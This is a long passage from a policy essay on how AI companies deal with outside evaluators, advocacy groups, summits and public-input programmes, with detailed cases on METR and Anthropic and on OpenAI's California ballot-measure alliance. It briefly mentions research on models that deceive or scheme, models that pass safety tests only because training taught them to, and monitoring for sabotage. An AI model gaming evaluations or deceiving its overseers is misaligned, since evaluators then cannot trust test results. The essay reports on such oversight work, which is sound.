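In November 2026, OpenAI made similar arrangements with four organisations at once. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study what happens inside AI models. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

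| Arrangement | Evaluator | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR, at four companies | No company veto, but each company could redact its non-public information or leave silently beforehand |
| Study of Anthropic's research, August to October 2026 | METR | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say that it had |
| Employee-like access at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six METR staff | No company veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
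| Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture | Several organisations | More limited rights to publish than METR has |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments, announced November 2026 | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

OpenAI's four evaluators have different expertise, and if one is too lenient, another may notice. It would also look bad for OpenAI if several of them complained about the same redaction. But if each has a narrow scope, a serious problem could go unexamined, and a company with four evaluators can more easily drop the most troublesome one. The agreements are only a few weeks old, so there is little evidence yet on whether the advantages outweigh the drawbacks.

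An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may find it hard to refuse a company's request to delay publication, even if such a request sounds weaker than a right to redact. A delay also matters more in AI than in most industries, because a finding about one model may be out of date by the time the public reads it.

Anthropic uses a wider range of evaluators. Besides METR, it works with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and Accenture, a large consulting firm. It was also in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

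Accenture's independence is harder to defend than METR's. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But in December 2025 it announced a major expansion of its commercial partnership with Accenture (Anthropic, 2025). The companies were forming a business group built around Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on it.

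Accenture has many other clients and could survive without Anthropic, but it sells services based on Claude, so a damaging report about Claude's safety could cost it business even if Anthropic never complained. METR has no comparable product to sell. Accenture's more limited right to publish makes the problem worse, because readers have less evidence for judging whether the commercial relationship affected its work.

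### Can METR check Anthropic?

Four days after Amodei's essay, the newsletter writer SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not do the job Amodei had described. Gyges's objections concern personal ties, staffing, money and authority.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges contends that accountants' conflict-of-interest rules would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and disclosed the job offer in its November report, though disclosure lets readers discount a conclusion without removing the tie.

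Gyges compares METR's roughly 35 employees with Anthropic's thousands. The November assessment took two and a half full-time staff about 11 weeks, which was enough to answer one important question about the company but not to monitor everything it does. Auditors generally check samples instead of every transaction, so METR does not need to match Anthropic's size. It does need to choose its own samples, which it could not fully do because Anthropic could decline individual requests.

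METR is funded by donations. It accepts no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of leading AI developers, but it does use what it calls "significant free tokens". Gyges argues that these are worth millions of dollars, since tokens are the main product that AI companies sell. METR can't pay salaries with tokens, but losing them would make some of its research much more expensive.

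Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at RAND, a research organisation, which had received money from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to reach METR but concedes that this is impossible to prove. METR has many other supporters, and its *Updates* reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it depends less on any one of them.

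METR's later experience best supports the objection about authority, which Gyges ranked last of the four. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss a government supervisor. Anthropic used a milder form of this power during the assessment. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. That division would be useful evidence of whether a developer that calls for a slowdown follows its own advice, but METR could only report that the check had not happened.

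The best argument for embedding evaluators is that some facts about AI safety are visible only from inside a company. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in July 2026 and compared it with earlier versions saved during training. But Apollo's *Scheming research* also calls for outsiders to assess training runs, which they cannot do without a developer's internal records. Apollo has an interest in this argument because OpenAI has since chosen it as an embedded assessor, but that interest doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

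A model may do well in a test because it is safe or because its training taught it to do well on tests of that kind, and Cotra notes that it is hard to tell which. An evaluator who can see what the developer rewarded during training has a better chance of telling than one who has only the finished model. METR had also argued in January 2025 that testing before public release was not enough, because a model could be dangerous while only the developer's staff were using it.

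METR's November report supports both the argument for access and Gyges' argument about authority. Only an insider could discover that Anthropic's private estimate was closer to two than its public wording suggested. Gyges wrote before METR published this finding, which an evaluator that only wanted to please its host would probably have left out. But METR could not require Anthropic to correct its August report, release the evidence or restore the check it had dropped. Embedded evaluators can tell the public more than outsiders can, but they could compel a company to act only if a law or an enforceable contract let them. Even with legal authority, they might grow too close to the company, as resident bank examiners may with the banks they supervise.

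### What changed at Anthropic?

METR's clearest effects have been on Anthropic's documents and monitoring. In March 2026, METR reviewed the company's February report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR 2026). Anthropic gave METR a revised version on 3 March, and METR expected the company to update the public report to match. Anthropic also fixed some of the weaknesses METR's researcher had found in its monitoring. None of these changes is known to have delayed a model or changed how Anthropic trained one.

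It is hard to know what Anthropic would have done without METR. It might have revised its report anyway after comments from its own staff. The monitoring fixes are better evidence of METR's influence, because METR described some of the weaknesses as new. The November assessment is too recent to have changed much. Anthropic had broadly accepted its conclusions by 4 December, but Amodei had already called for a slowdown before METR published it.

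METR's disagreements with Anthropic were unusually visible. Anyone could read that METR found one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate in May and one of its public statements too low in November. By comparison, the vote of OpenAI's well-being council became public only through a leak. But the public could not see the evidence behind METR's judgment, or how METR had decided which redactions to challenge.

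Anthropic gained a good deal in return. Amodei could present his company as the first to take a step he was urging on the whole industry, and the Associated Press described METR as an independent monitoring group. METR published its report two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. A finding that the company was improving its models twice as fast as before may have alarmed people who worry about AI, but it could also have appealed to investors. METR's criticism of the August report offered Anthropic no such benefit, so it is stronger evidence of METR's independence than this finding.

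Anthropic also used its relationship with METR in its reply to Parliament. White began the answer by explaining that the company had given METR internal data so that an independent organisation could assess it, then declined to show the committee what METR had seen.

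## What happens when an advocacy group becomes a partner?

Unlike evaluators, advocacy groups can help a company pass or stop a law. In January 2026 OpenAI formed an alliance with Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families and campaigns for stricter rules on products that children use. A few months earlier, the two had been on opposite sides of a California bill.

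### From a veto to rival ballot measures

In 2025 Common Sense sponsored AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan about companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and maintain a relationship over time. The bill would have barred developers from offering a companion chatbot to children if it was foreseeably capable of harming them, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. Other advocates joined Common Sense in supporting the bill in *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*.

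Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 and signed a milder bill, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243. That law requires chatbot companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind minors that they are talking to AI. People injured by a violation can sue.

Common Sense then tried to bypass the governor. Californians can put a proposed law to voters if they collect enough signatures, and Common Sense's founder, Jim Steyer, filed such an initiative on 22 October, according to Ballotpedia (2025). A law firm submitted OpenAI's rival measure, *Initiative 25-0036* (2025), on 5 December. It largely repeated what SB 243 already required. Under the terms of both measures, if both passed, only the one with more votes would take effect. Critics told CalMatters that OpenAI was trying to block stronger protections.

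On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced a merged measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the new text, but *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026) shows that the state recorded the measure as an amendment to OpenAI's initiative.

### What each side conceded

The Legislative Analyst's Office (2025), which advises California's lawmakers, had summarised Common Sense's original draft a month earlier. The table compares that draft with the text of the merged *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026).

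| Subject | Common Sense's original draft | Merged measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots for children | Banned companion chatbots capable of, for example, encouraging harmful behaviour | No ban, but developers had to assess and reduce risks |
| Families' right to sue | New right to $5,000 per violation (up to $1 million per child) or three times actual damages, whichever was greater | No new right, but the existing one under SB 243 remained |
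| State penalties | $25,000 per violation | Up to $1,000, or $10,000 for wilful violations or false information |
| Audits | Independent, with summaries in a public database | Independent and annual, with public summaries but confidential full reports |
| Sale of personal data | All businesses needed consent from users aged 13 to 17, and from parents of younger children | AI companies needed consent from parents of everyone under 18 |
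| Devices in schools | Banned during instructional time by July 2027 | Dropped |

Common Sense therefore gave up the new right to sue that it had proposed for families, but they would have kept the narrower right they already had. For example, if a chatbot broke the new rules 100 times with one child, whose injuries cost the family $300,000, the original draft would have let the family seek $900,000 and the state $2.5 million. Under the merged measure, the family would have had to use other laws to recover its $300,000. The state could have sought $100,000, or $1 million if the company had broken the rules wilfully.

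The merged text also made class actions harder. It expressly preserved claims under other state laws only for individual children and parents, and it barred anyone from suing under California's unfair competition law over a breach of the new rules.

Losing the school ban mattered less, because California already required schools to adopt policies limiting or prohibiting smartphones by July 2026.

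OpenAI accepted age estimation, yearly risk assessments, independent audits at its own expense, parental controls and a ban on advertising targeted at children. Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)* includes none of these in its summary of OpenAI's December draft. Such clear records of a company's position before and after a deal are rare, and this one suggests that Common Sense had real influence. But a company that expects to negotiate has reason to start with a weak offer, so comparing the two drafts probably exaggerates how much OpenAI conceded.

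Some of the concessions also required little of OpenAI, which was adding parental controls and age prediction to ChatGPT anyway. The audits and penalties are better evidence of Common Sense's influence, because they would have let outsiders check OpenAI's work and the state punish its failures.

The announcement made the measure sound stricter than it was. Common Sense said it would prevent AI systems from manipulating children by simulating romantic relationships, but the text covered romantic role-play only if it included sexually explicit content or instructions for the child to engage in sexual conduct, or if it materially interfered with the child's real relationships.

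### Why they made a deal

Steyer said he did not want to confuse voters with competing measures and would use whatever route got protections into law. Common Sense's polling showed overwhelming support for stronger rules, but a popular measure can still lose to a well-funded campaign. In 2020, companies such as Uber and DoorDash spent $200 million on a successful California ballot measure that exempted them from giving their drivers full employee benefits.

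Steyer also hoped to avoid a campaign, telling reporters that ideally the legislature would quickly pass a similar law, which "would save us a lot of money", according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*. OpenAI and Steyer's group had previously produced AI guidelines and educational materials together.

OpenAI was unusually open about what it wanted from its partner. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told KQED that Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. He said building trust was "incredibly important for the societal license to be able to operate". Several families were suing OpenAI at the time over suicides and delusions they blamed on ChatGPT.

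### How the deal divided child-safety groups

Common Sense had negotiated without the groups that had campaigned beside it for AB 1064. John Bennett directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), which joined Tech Oversight California in writing to lawmakers to criticise the ballot measure. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, he said the private negotiations were the first thing that alarmed him. He had expected Common Sense to use a very strong ballot measure as leverage in the legislature.

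The two groups also objected that the measure defined severe harm too narrowly. Developers had to assess only the risk of significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, which left out mental distress. The objection is largely fair, although other clauses did require reasonable steps against emotional dependence and content that encourages eating disorders.

Bennett also worried that the law would be hard to improve. Changing it would have required a two-thirds vote in both houses, and any change had to further the measure's original purposes. Padilla raised a similar concern, saying legislative hearings would give more people a say. The measure's text changed only ordinary law, though he thought it would amend the state constitution, as CalMatters and KQED had reported. California's legislature normally can't amend a law passed by voters without their approval,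 so the two-thirds rule was more flexible than the default. It was still much stricter than the simple majority most bills need.

A deal with one group may weaken the others. Suppose several groups support a strict measure that each values at 100, and together they have a 50% chance of winning, so the campaign is worth 50 to each. A company offers a compromise that one group values at 60, because it cares mostly about audits, and the others value at 30, because they care mostly about the right to sue. The first group accepts. Without its money and reputation, the others' chance of winning falls to 20%, and the campaign is worth 20 to each of them. They may then settle for the compromise they would have rejected while the movement was united.

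The company in this example only has to find the group whose priorities are easiest to satisfy, as tobacco companies did when they looked for moderates among their opponents. Nobody in the example has to be dishonest or take a bribe.

The other groups in California did not settle. After Common Sense met opponents in February, Common Sense and OpenAI put the initiative on hold and pursued legislation instead, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. On 12 February, Fairplay (2026) and another advocacy group, Encode AI, welcomed the decision but promised to oppose any bill that copied the initiative. They objected to the industry "writing its own rules" on children's safety.

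But the initiative had not gone away completely. In March a coalition that included the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) urged OpenAI to withdraw it in full. The coalition was angry mostly at OpenAI, and EPIC (2026) said the initiative "was designed to protect OpenAI, not children".

### Did the groups know who was paying?

OpenAI pledged $10 million to support the measure, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. OpenAI was the only funder of the campaign organisation, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. Three lawyers for OpenAI set it up on 8 January, the day before the public announcement.

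Some groups that the Coalition approached did not know that OpenAI was involved. The San Francisco Standard uncovered the story, and Mysterium VPN, a software company, recounts its findings in a blog post. Emails to child-safety groups in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense", and OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer. When the Coalition launched publicly on 17 March, its homepage and list of members did not mention OpenAI.

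By then the Coalition was asking groups to endorse a list of policy priorities, which the Standard called "vague but fairly uncontroversial". Two of the 14 groups listed as members resigned after learning about OpenAI's role. Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work* reports that one organiser described the outreach emails as "pretty misleading". Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, found out before joining and declined.

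OpenAI publicly supported the ballot measure from the start, so a careful reader could have guessed that it was involved in the Coalition. It was much harder to learn that OpenAI had founded the Coalition and paid all its costs. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarises an NBC Bay Area report that described OpenAI as "joining forces" with the group.

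The missing information affected both the groups and their audience. A child-safety group that thinks it is joining other parents and advocates has no reason to weigh a company's motives, as it would before knowingly endorsing the company's policies. Lawmakers who saw 14 names could have mistaken OpenAI's campaign for independent agreement among its likely critics. The policies may have been sensible, but OpenAI appeared to have broader support than it did.

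### The law that replaced the measure

Voters never decided on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks instead wrote a bill, SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability. The law also requires companies to determine users' ages and undergo independent audits, two of the main demands that OpenAI had accepted in January.

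The final negotiations were less public than the hearings. On 28 August, three days before the legislature passed the bill, lawmakers amended it to narrow the circumstances in which families could sue. Sam Altman had tried to speak to Newsom that week, according to a Politico report cited in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety Bill Passed*. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly. It is unclear whether OpenAI had anything to do with the amendment.

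In a letter to Newsom dated the same day, OpenAI (2026) backed the bill and cited its own "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act". The letter linked to Common Sense's January announcement, in which Common Sense had claimed authorship of the measure. OpenAI's public statement, *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety* (O’Leary, 2026), also mentioned the measure. Although the initiative never reached the ballot, OpenAI could cite it as a record of supporting child safety.

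The alliance may have helped the bill become law. OpenAI lobbied against a children's chatbot bill in 2025, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. He signed another in 2026, this time with OpenAI's support. OpenAI had publicly endorsed audits and age checks that January, so fighting them in August would have been embarrassing. The bill probably did not need OpenAI's help in the legislature, since the state senate had already passed it 39–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). OpenAI's support more likely mattered to Newsom, who could otherwise have expected the industry to ask for another veto.

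But Newsom had other reasons to sign. Public opinion had turned against AI companies, more stories had appeared about children who died after talking to chatbots, and many people expected him to run for president. SB 1119 was also more moderate than the bill he had vetoed, so he might have signed it even if OpenAI had objected.

The groups that rejected the January deal also deserve some credit. They had objected to its limits on lawsuits and to the two-thirds rule. The new law still lets families sue in some circumstances, and the legislature can amend it by the usual majority. If the groups had accepted the deal and voters had approved it, its narrower terms would have been much harder to change.

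Common Sense continued to criticise OpenAI. In May it launched a Youth AI Safety Institute to test AI products, with funding from donors including Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and said the institute had complete control over its published results (Common Sense Media, 2026). In October it called ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" after extensive testing found that the product failed in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026). OpenAI had cited the same product in its letter to Newsom as proof of its commitment to protecting teenagers.

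Common Sense's original ballot measure would have barred children from products in an "unacceptable risk" category, although the state would have set the criteria. Without that ban, Common Sense could warn parents about ChatGPT for Teens but could not use its findings to get the product withdrawn.

### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

The alliance in California produced a detailed text within weeks. The Partnership on AI has worked much more slowly, and its civil society members have had less to bargain with. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 to develop good practices for AI. Access Now, which defends people's rights online, was one of the campaign groups that later joined.

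Access Now resigned in October 2020. In its resignation letter, it said it had learned from other members but had not found that the partnership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also thought the role for groups like itself was shrinking. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and a body that included sellers of the technology was unlikely to support one.

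The partnership had published some critical work. In a 2019 report, it warned American courts against relying on software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend or miss a hearing. Its largest members were not the main sellers of that software, so they could accept the report with little harm to their own interests.

Facial recognition was a harder test, and the companies changed course under pressure from outside the partnership. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the business, Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law regulated it. The protests threatened the companies' reputations in a way that the partnership's internal discussions had not.

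Access Now's resignation drew attention to the partnership's weaknesses, but no product or law depended on Access Now's membership. Common Sense had more leverage with OpenAI because it came with a ballot measure that voters might have passed ten months later.

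## Do summits and public dialogues change company decisions?

Critics who attend a summit, debate a developer's researcher on stage or answer a developer's questionnaire usually have only their arguments to influence the company, whereas Common Sense Media also had a ballot measure. These exchanges attract a lot of attention, so a developer can look open by taking part, but it rarely has to agree to anything.

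### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain held the first of four international AI summits at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The prime minister's representative said only 100 people were invited because the venue was small, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and human rights groups, protested in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) summarises their complaints that a few corporations were trying to shape the rules, and that the summit paid too much attention to speculative risks and too little to the harm AI was already doing.

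Some critics got in, including the Future of Life Institute, which had called that March for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the concentration of power in technology companies. The Future of Life Institute most wanted the pause and AI Now most wanted enforceable regulation, but they got neither.

At the Bletchley summit, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. British and American government institutes later tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, so both companies kept the promise for at least some models. But the critics at Bletchley probably did not cause the agreement, because Sunak had already announced in June 2023 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain early access to their models.

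The companies made their most detailed promises at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to sign a set of safety commitments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework defining which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* notes that the companies had to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

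Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". A company could quote his support without mentioning that condition.

The record on these promises is mixed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that have published a policy, including 10 of the 16 original signatories. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that signatories had fallen short and warned against companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they do not keep (press release, reposted by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, 2025). Some of the published policies contained disclaimers that would let a company do less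 if its competitors did less.

Still, the Seoul deadline seems to have changed what some companies did. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their policies in the days before the French summit. They might have written such policies eventually, but all three are unlikely to have finished in the same week by coincidence.

The idea behind the policies came from outside the companies. METR says it introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic became the first company to pilot such a policy that September, before the Bletchley summit. METR is describing its own role, but the dates support its account. An outside group therefore influenced the Seoul promises without having to win an argument at a summit. It proposed the idea, one developer tried it, and two governments then got others to commit to it by a fixed date.

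### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit in February 2025 did not produce a comparable set of safety promises. France invited many more people than Britain had, including campaign groups, and put more emphasis on investment and on AI that serves the public interest. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wanted more discussion of hypothetical future dangers, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The groups excluded from Bletchley had used the same phrase about that summit, but they had wanted less discussion of such dangers.

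In January 2026, a month before the fourth summit, the AI Now Institute (2026) argued that summits could give voluntary promises legitimacy and create an "illusion of progress" while companies carried on as usual. The institute had attended the Bletchley summit, and it asked how groups like itself should approach the next one.

India hosted that summit in New Delhi. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) report in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* that it had 600,000 participants. They also report criticism that companies had captured the event and that organisers had physically excluded civil society (campaign groups, charities and other organisations outside government and business). Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026) called engagement with civil society and affected communities "woefully absent from the start".

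The programme gives some support to these complaints. A critic quoted in The Federal's *India AI Impact Summit 2026, Delhi* (2026) analysed the summit's 793 public events and found that government bodies helped organise about 40% of the sessions, while multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%. That would leave roughly 200 sessions for everyone else, including universities. A rough keyword search described in Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Impact Summit promises little more than spectacle* found that words such as "accountability", "surveillance" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the high-level sessions.

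A session's organiser does not determine everything said in it, and 200 sessions is still a lot, but attendees had little access to the chief executives. According to *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, an opinion article in the Deccan Herald, the summit's organisers shut most attendees out of the main day, and its programme had no time for dialogue or dissent. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the summit brought large investment announcements but few binding commitments. The small Bletchley summit may have given the few critics it admitted better access to developers than the huge New Delhi summit gave most of its participants.

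### A debate and a meeting with religious leaders

A public debate gives a critic equal time and makes the disagreement obvious. On 25 March 2025, the Computer History Museum in California staged one between Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI. Bender and her co-authors popularised the term "stochastic parrot" for a language model that produces plausible text without understanding it. Bubeck led a 2023 study that found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4.

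The Computer History Museum held the event with the magazine IEEE Spectrum, one of whose editors moderated, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded it, according to the museum's *The Great Chatbot Debate* (2025). No developer organised or paid for the event. Audience members could submit questions and vote for a winner, and the museum put the recording online.

The debate between Bender and OpenAI's Bubeck over whether chatbots really understand language is not known to have changed anything at OpenAI, and it was not designed to. No product decision depended on the answer. Bubeck was there as a scientist, so he could not have committed the company to a new policy even if Bender had persuaded him. OpenAI gained little legitimacy from Bender, because nobody was likely to mistake its opponent in a debate for a supporter.

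Religious leaders' meetings with AI developers are easy to mistake for approval. In spring 2026, representatives of companies including Anthropic and OpenAI met leaders of several faiths in New York to discuss how to bring ethics into AI, at the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva-based group that also works on extremism and human trafficking, organised the roundtable and plans further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*.

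Many believers trust their religious leaders' moral judgment, so a company that consults those leaders may gain the moral legitimacy that Suchman described. *Tech is turning increasingly to religion in a quest to create ethical AI* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that advocates of AI regulation and safety were sceptical of the meeting. Neither company is known to have changed a model because of it.

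Anthropic's earlier contacts with religious leaders may have mattered more than the New York meeting. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that religious and ethics leaders helped with Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Anthropic published the latest version in January 2026, months before the meeting. It is difficult to tell which passages the religious leaders influenced, but they at least advised on a text that Anthropic uses in training.

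### Bryan Cranston and Sora

OpenAI responded much faster to a complaint from the actor Bryan Cranston. When the company launched its video generator Sora 2 to invited users in autumn 2025, some of them could make videos with his voice and likeness. He had not consented, although OpenAI's policy already required consent. Cranston alerted SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union.

On 20 October, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, two large talent agencies and the agencies' trade association issued a joint statement, which Geek Therapy reposted as *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. It also agreed to work with the union and agencies on further protections, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*.

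NPR (2025) reported that OpenAI's new safeguards would let all performers and other individuals, not just film stars, decide whether and how users could simulate them. The company also said it would block well-known characters from Sora's public feed and take down existing videos that broke its rules. The week before, it had agreed to remove fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained that they were disrespectful.

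Cranston and the union had several kinds of leverage. In September 2024, California's governor signed two laws on digital replicas of performers at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles. One restricts contracts that let a studio replace an actor with a digital copy, and the other protects performers who have died. Neither was written for an app that lets anyone make videos of living actors, but an older California law bars the commercial use of people's likenesses without their consent. SAG-AFTRA was also campaigning for a federal law, the NO FAKES Act, and a scandal involving a famous actor would have helped its case.

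OpenAI also had commercial reasons to avoid a dispute with the agencies and the union. The agencies represent many of the performers whose permission a video company might want, and the union had gone on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The artists who protested about the first version of Sora in 2024 had no comparable organisation representing them, and OpenAI responded by ending their early access.

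The timing and the joint statement make it likely that the complaint at least sped up OpenAI's fix. But OpenAI had required consent from the start, so on this point Cranston got the company to enforce its own rule, and it might have fixed such an embarrassing fault anyway.

OpenAI also benefited. Within weeks of the launch, the union and agencies were thanking it for listening. Vitrina's *Bryan Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and Agents Applaud Fixes to Open AI's Sora 2* quotes Sam Altman, who used the joint statement to point out that OpenAI had been an early supporter of the NO FAKES Act. In this case, OpenAI had done something specific to earn the praise, and users could check whether Sora still produced videos of Cranston.

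### OpenAI's requests for public input

Most people who object to an AI model have no union or agent. Developers have tried to hear from them by asking samples of the public how models should behave.

In May 2023, OpenAI announced a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. It received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries and gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic methods for setting rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that one team developed guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that each won more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Several other teams found that people's opinions could change from day to day.

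Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI and more supportive of how models behaved. A developer that relies on such volunteers could therefore unintentionally get a flattering result.

OpenAI promised to form a "Collective Alignment" team that would build public input into its systems. It published the team's first full results 19 months later in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranking four possible answers to each request and explaining their choice. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave.

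People agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Model Spec.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check with the participants that the proposals matched what they had meant. The company acknowledged these limits and said that one of its aims was "increasing legitimacy" for the way it shapes its models. It also warned that a process with so many automated steps might not provide enough legitimacy.

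The participants probably influenced the Model Spec, since OpenAI seems unlikely to have made all of the adopted changes without them. But they had no say in which changes it rejected. They also judged answers one at a time, so they could not weigh the wider risks that OpenAI considered in its review, such as large-scale political manipulation. That is a good reason for some kind of review, but it does not explain why only OpenAI should do it.

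### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the public to write rules for a chatbot. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a sample of 1,002 Americans, chosen to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region, proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Participants had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In trials without this requirement, many people had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. The requirement also excluded people who don't follow news about AI but may still be affected by it.

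After the moderators removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, 275 remained. Huang and colleagues sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions, and scored each statement by multiplying together the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement needed a score of at least about 0.72 to be included.

This method prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. Suppose 80% of participants belong to the larger group. If 95% of the larger group and only 40% of the smaller group support a statement, its overall support is 84%, but its score is only 0.38. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and is included, even though its overall support is barely higher.

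Anthropic's existing constitution also shaped the public version. Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off so that the public version would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, because they thought this would make the training more likely to work. The public version had 75 principles and Anthropic's had 58, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). About half of the concepts and values overlapped, but the public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

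The researchers then trained two small models in the same way, one on each constitution. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with especially large differences for disability and physical appearance. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, its account of the project, Anthropic called the overall difference in bias clear but small.

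Nobody outside the experiment used the public's model as a product, but Anthropic added a principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, when it released the Claude 3 models in March 2024 (*Claude 3 Model Card*, 2024). Anthropic thus credited the project with a specific change to a widely used product, though the change was a single principle that was unlikely to cost the company much.

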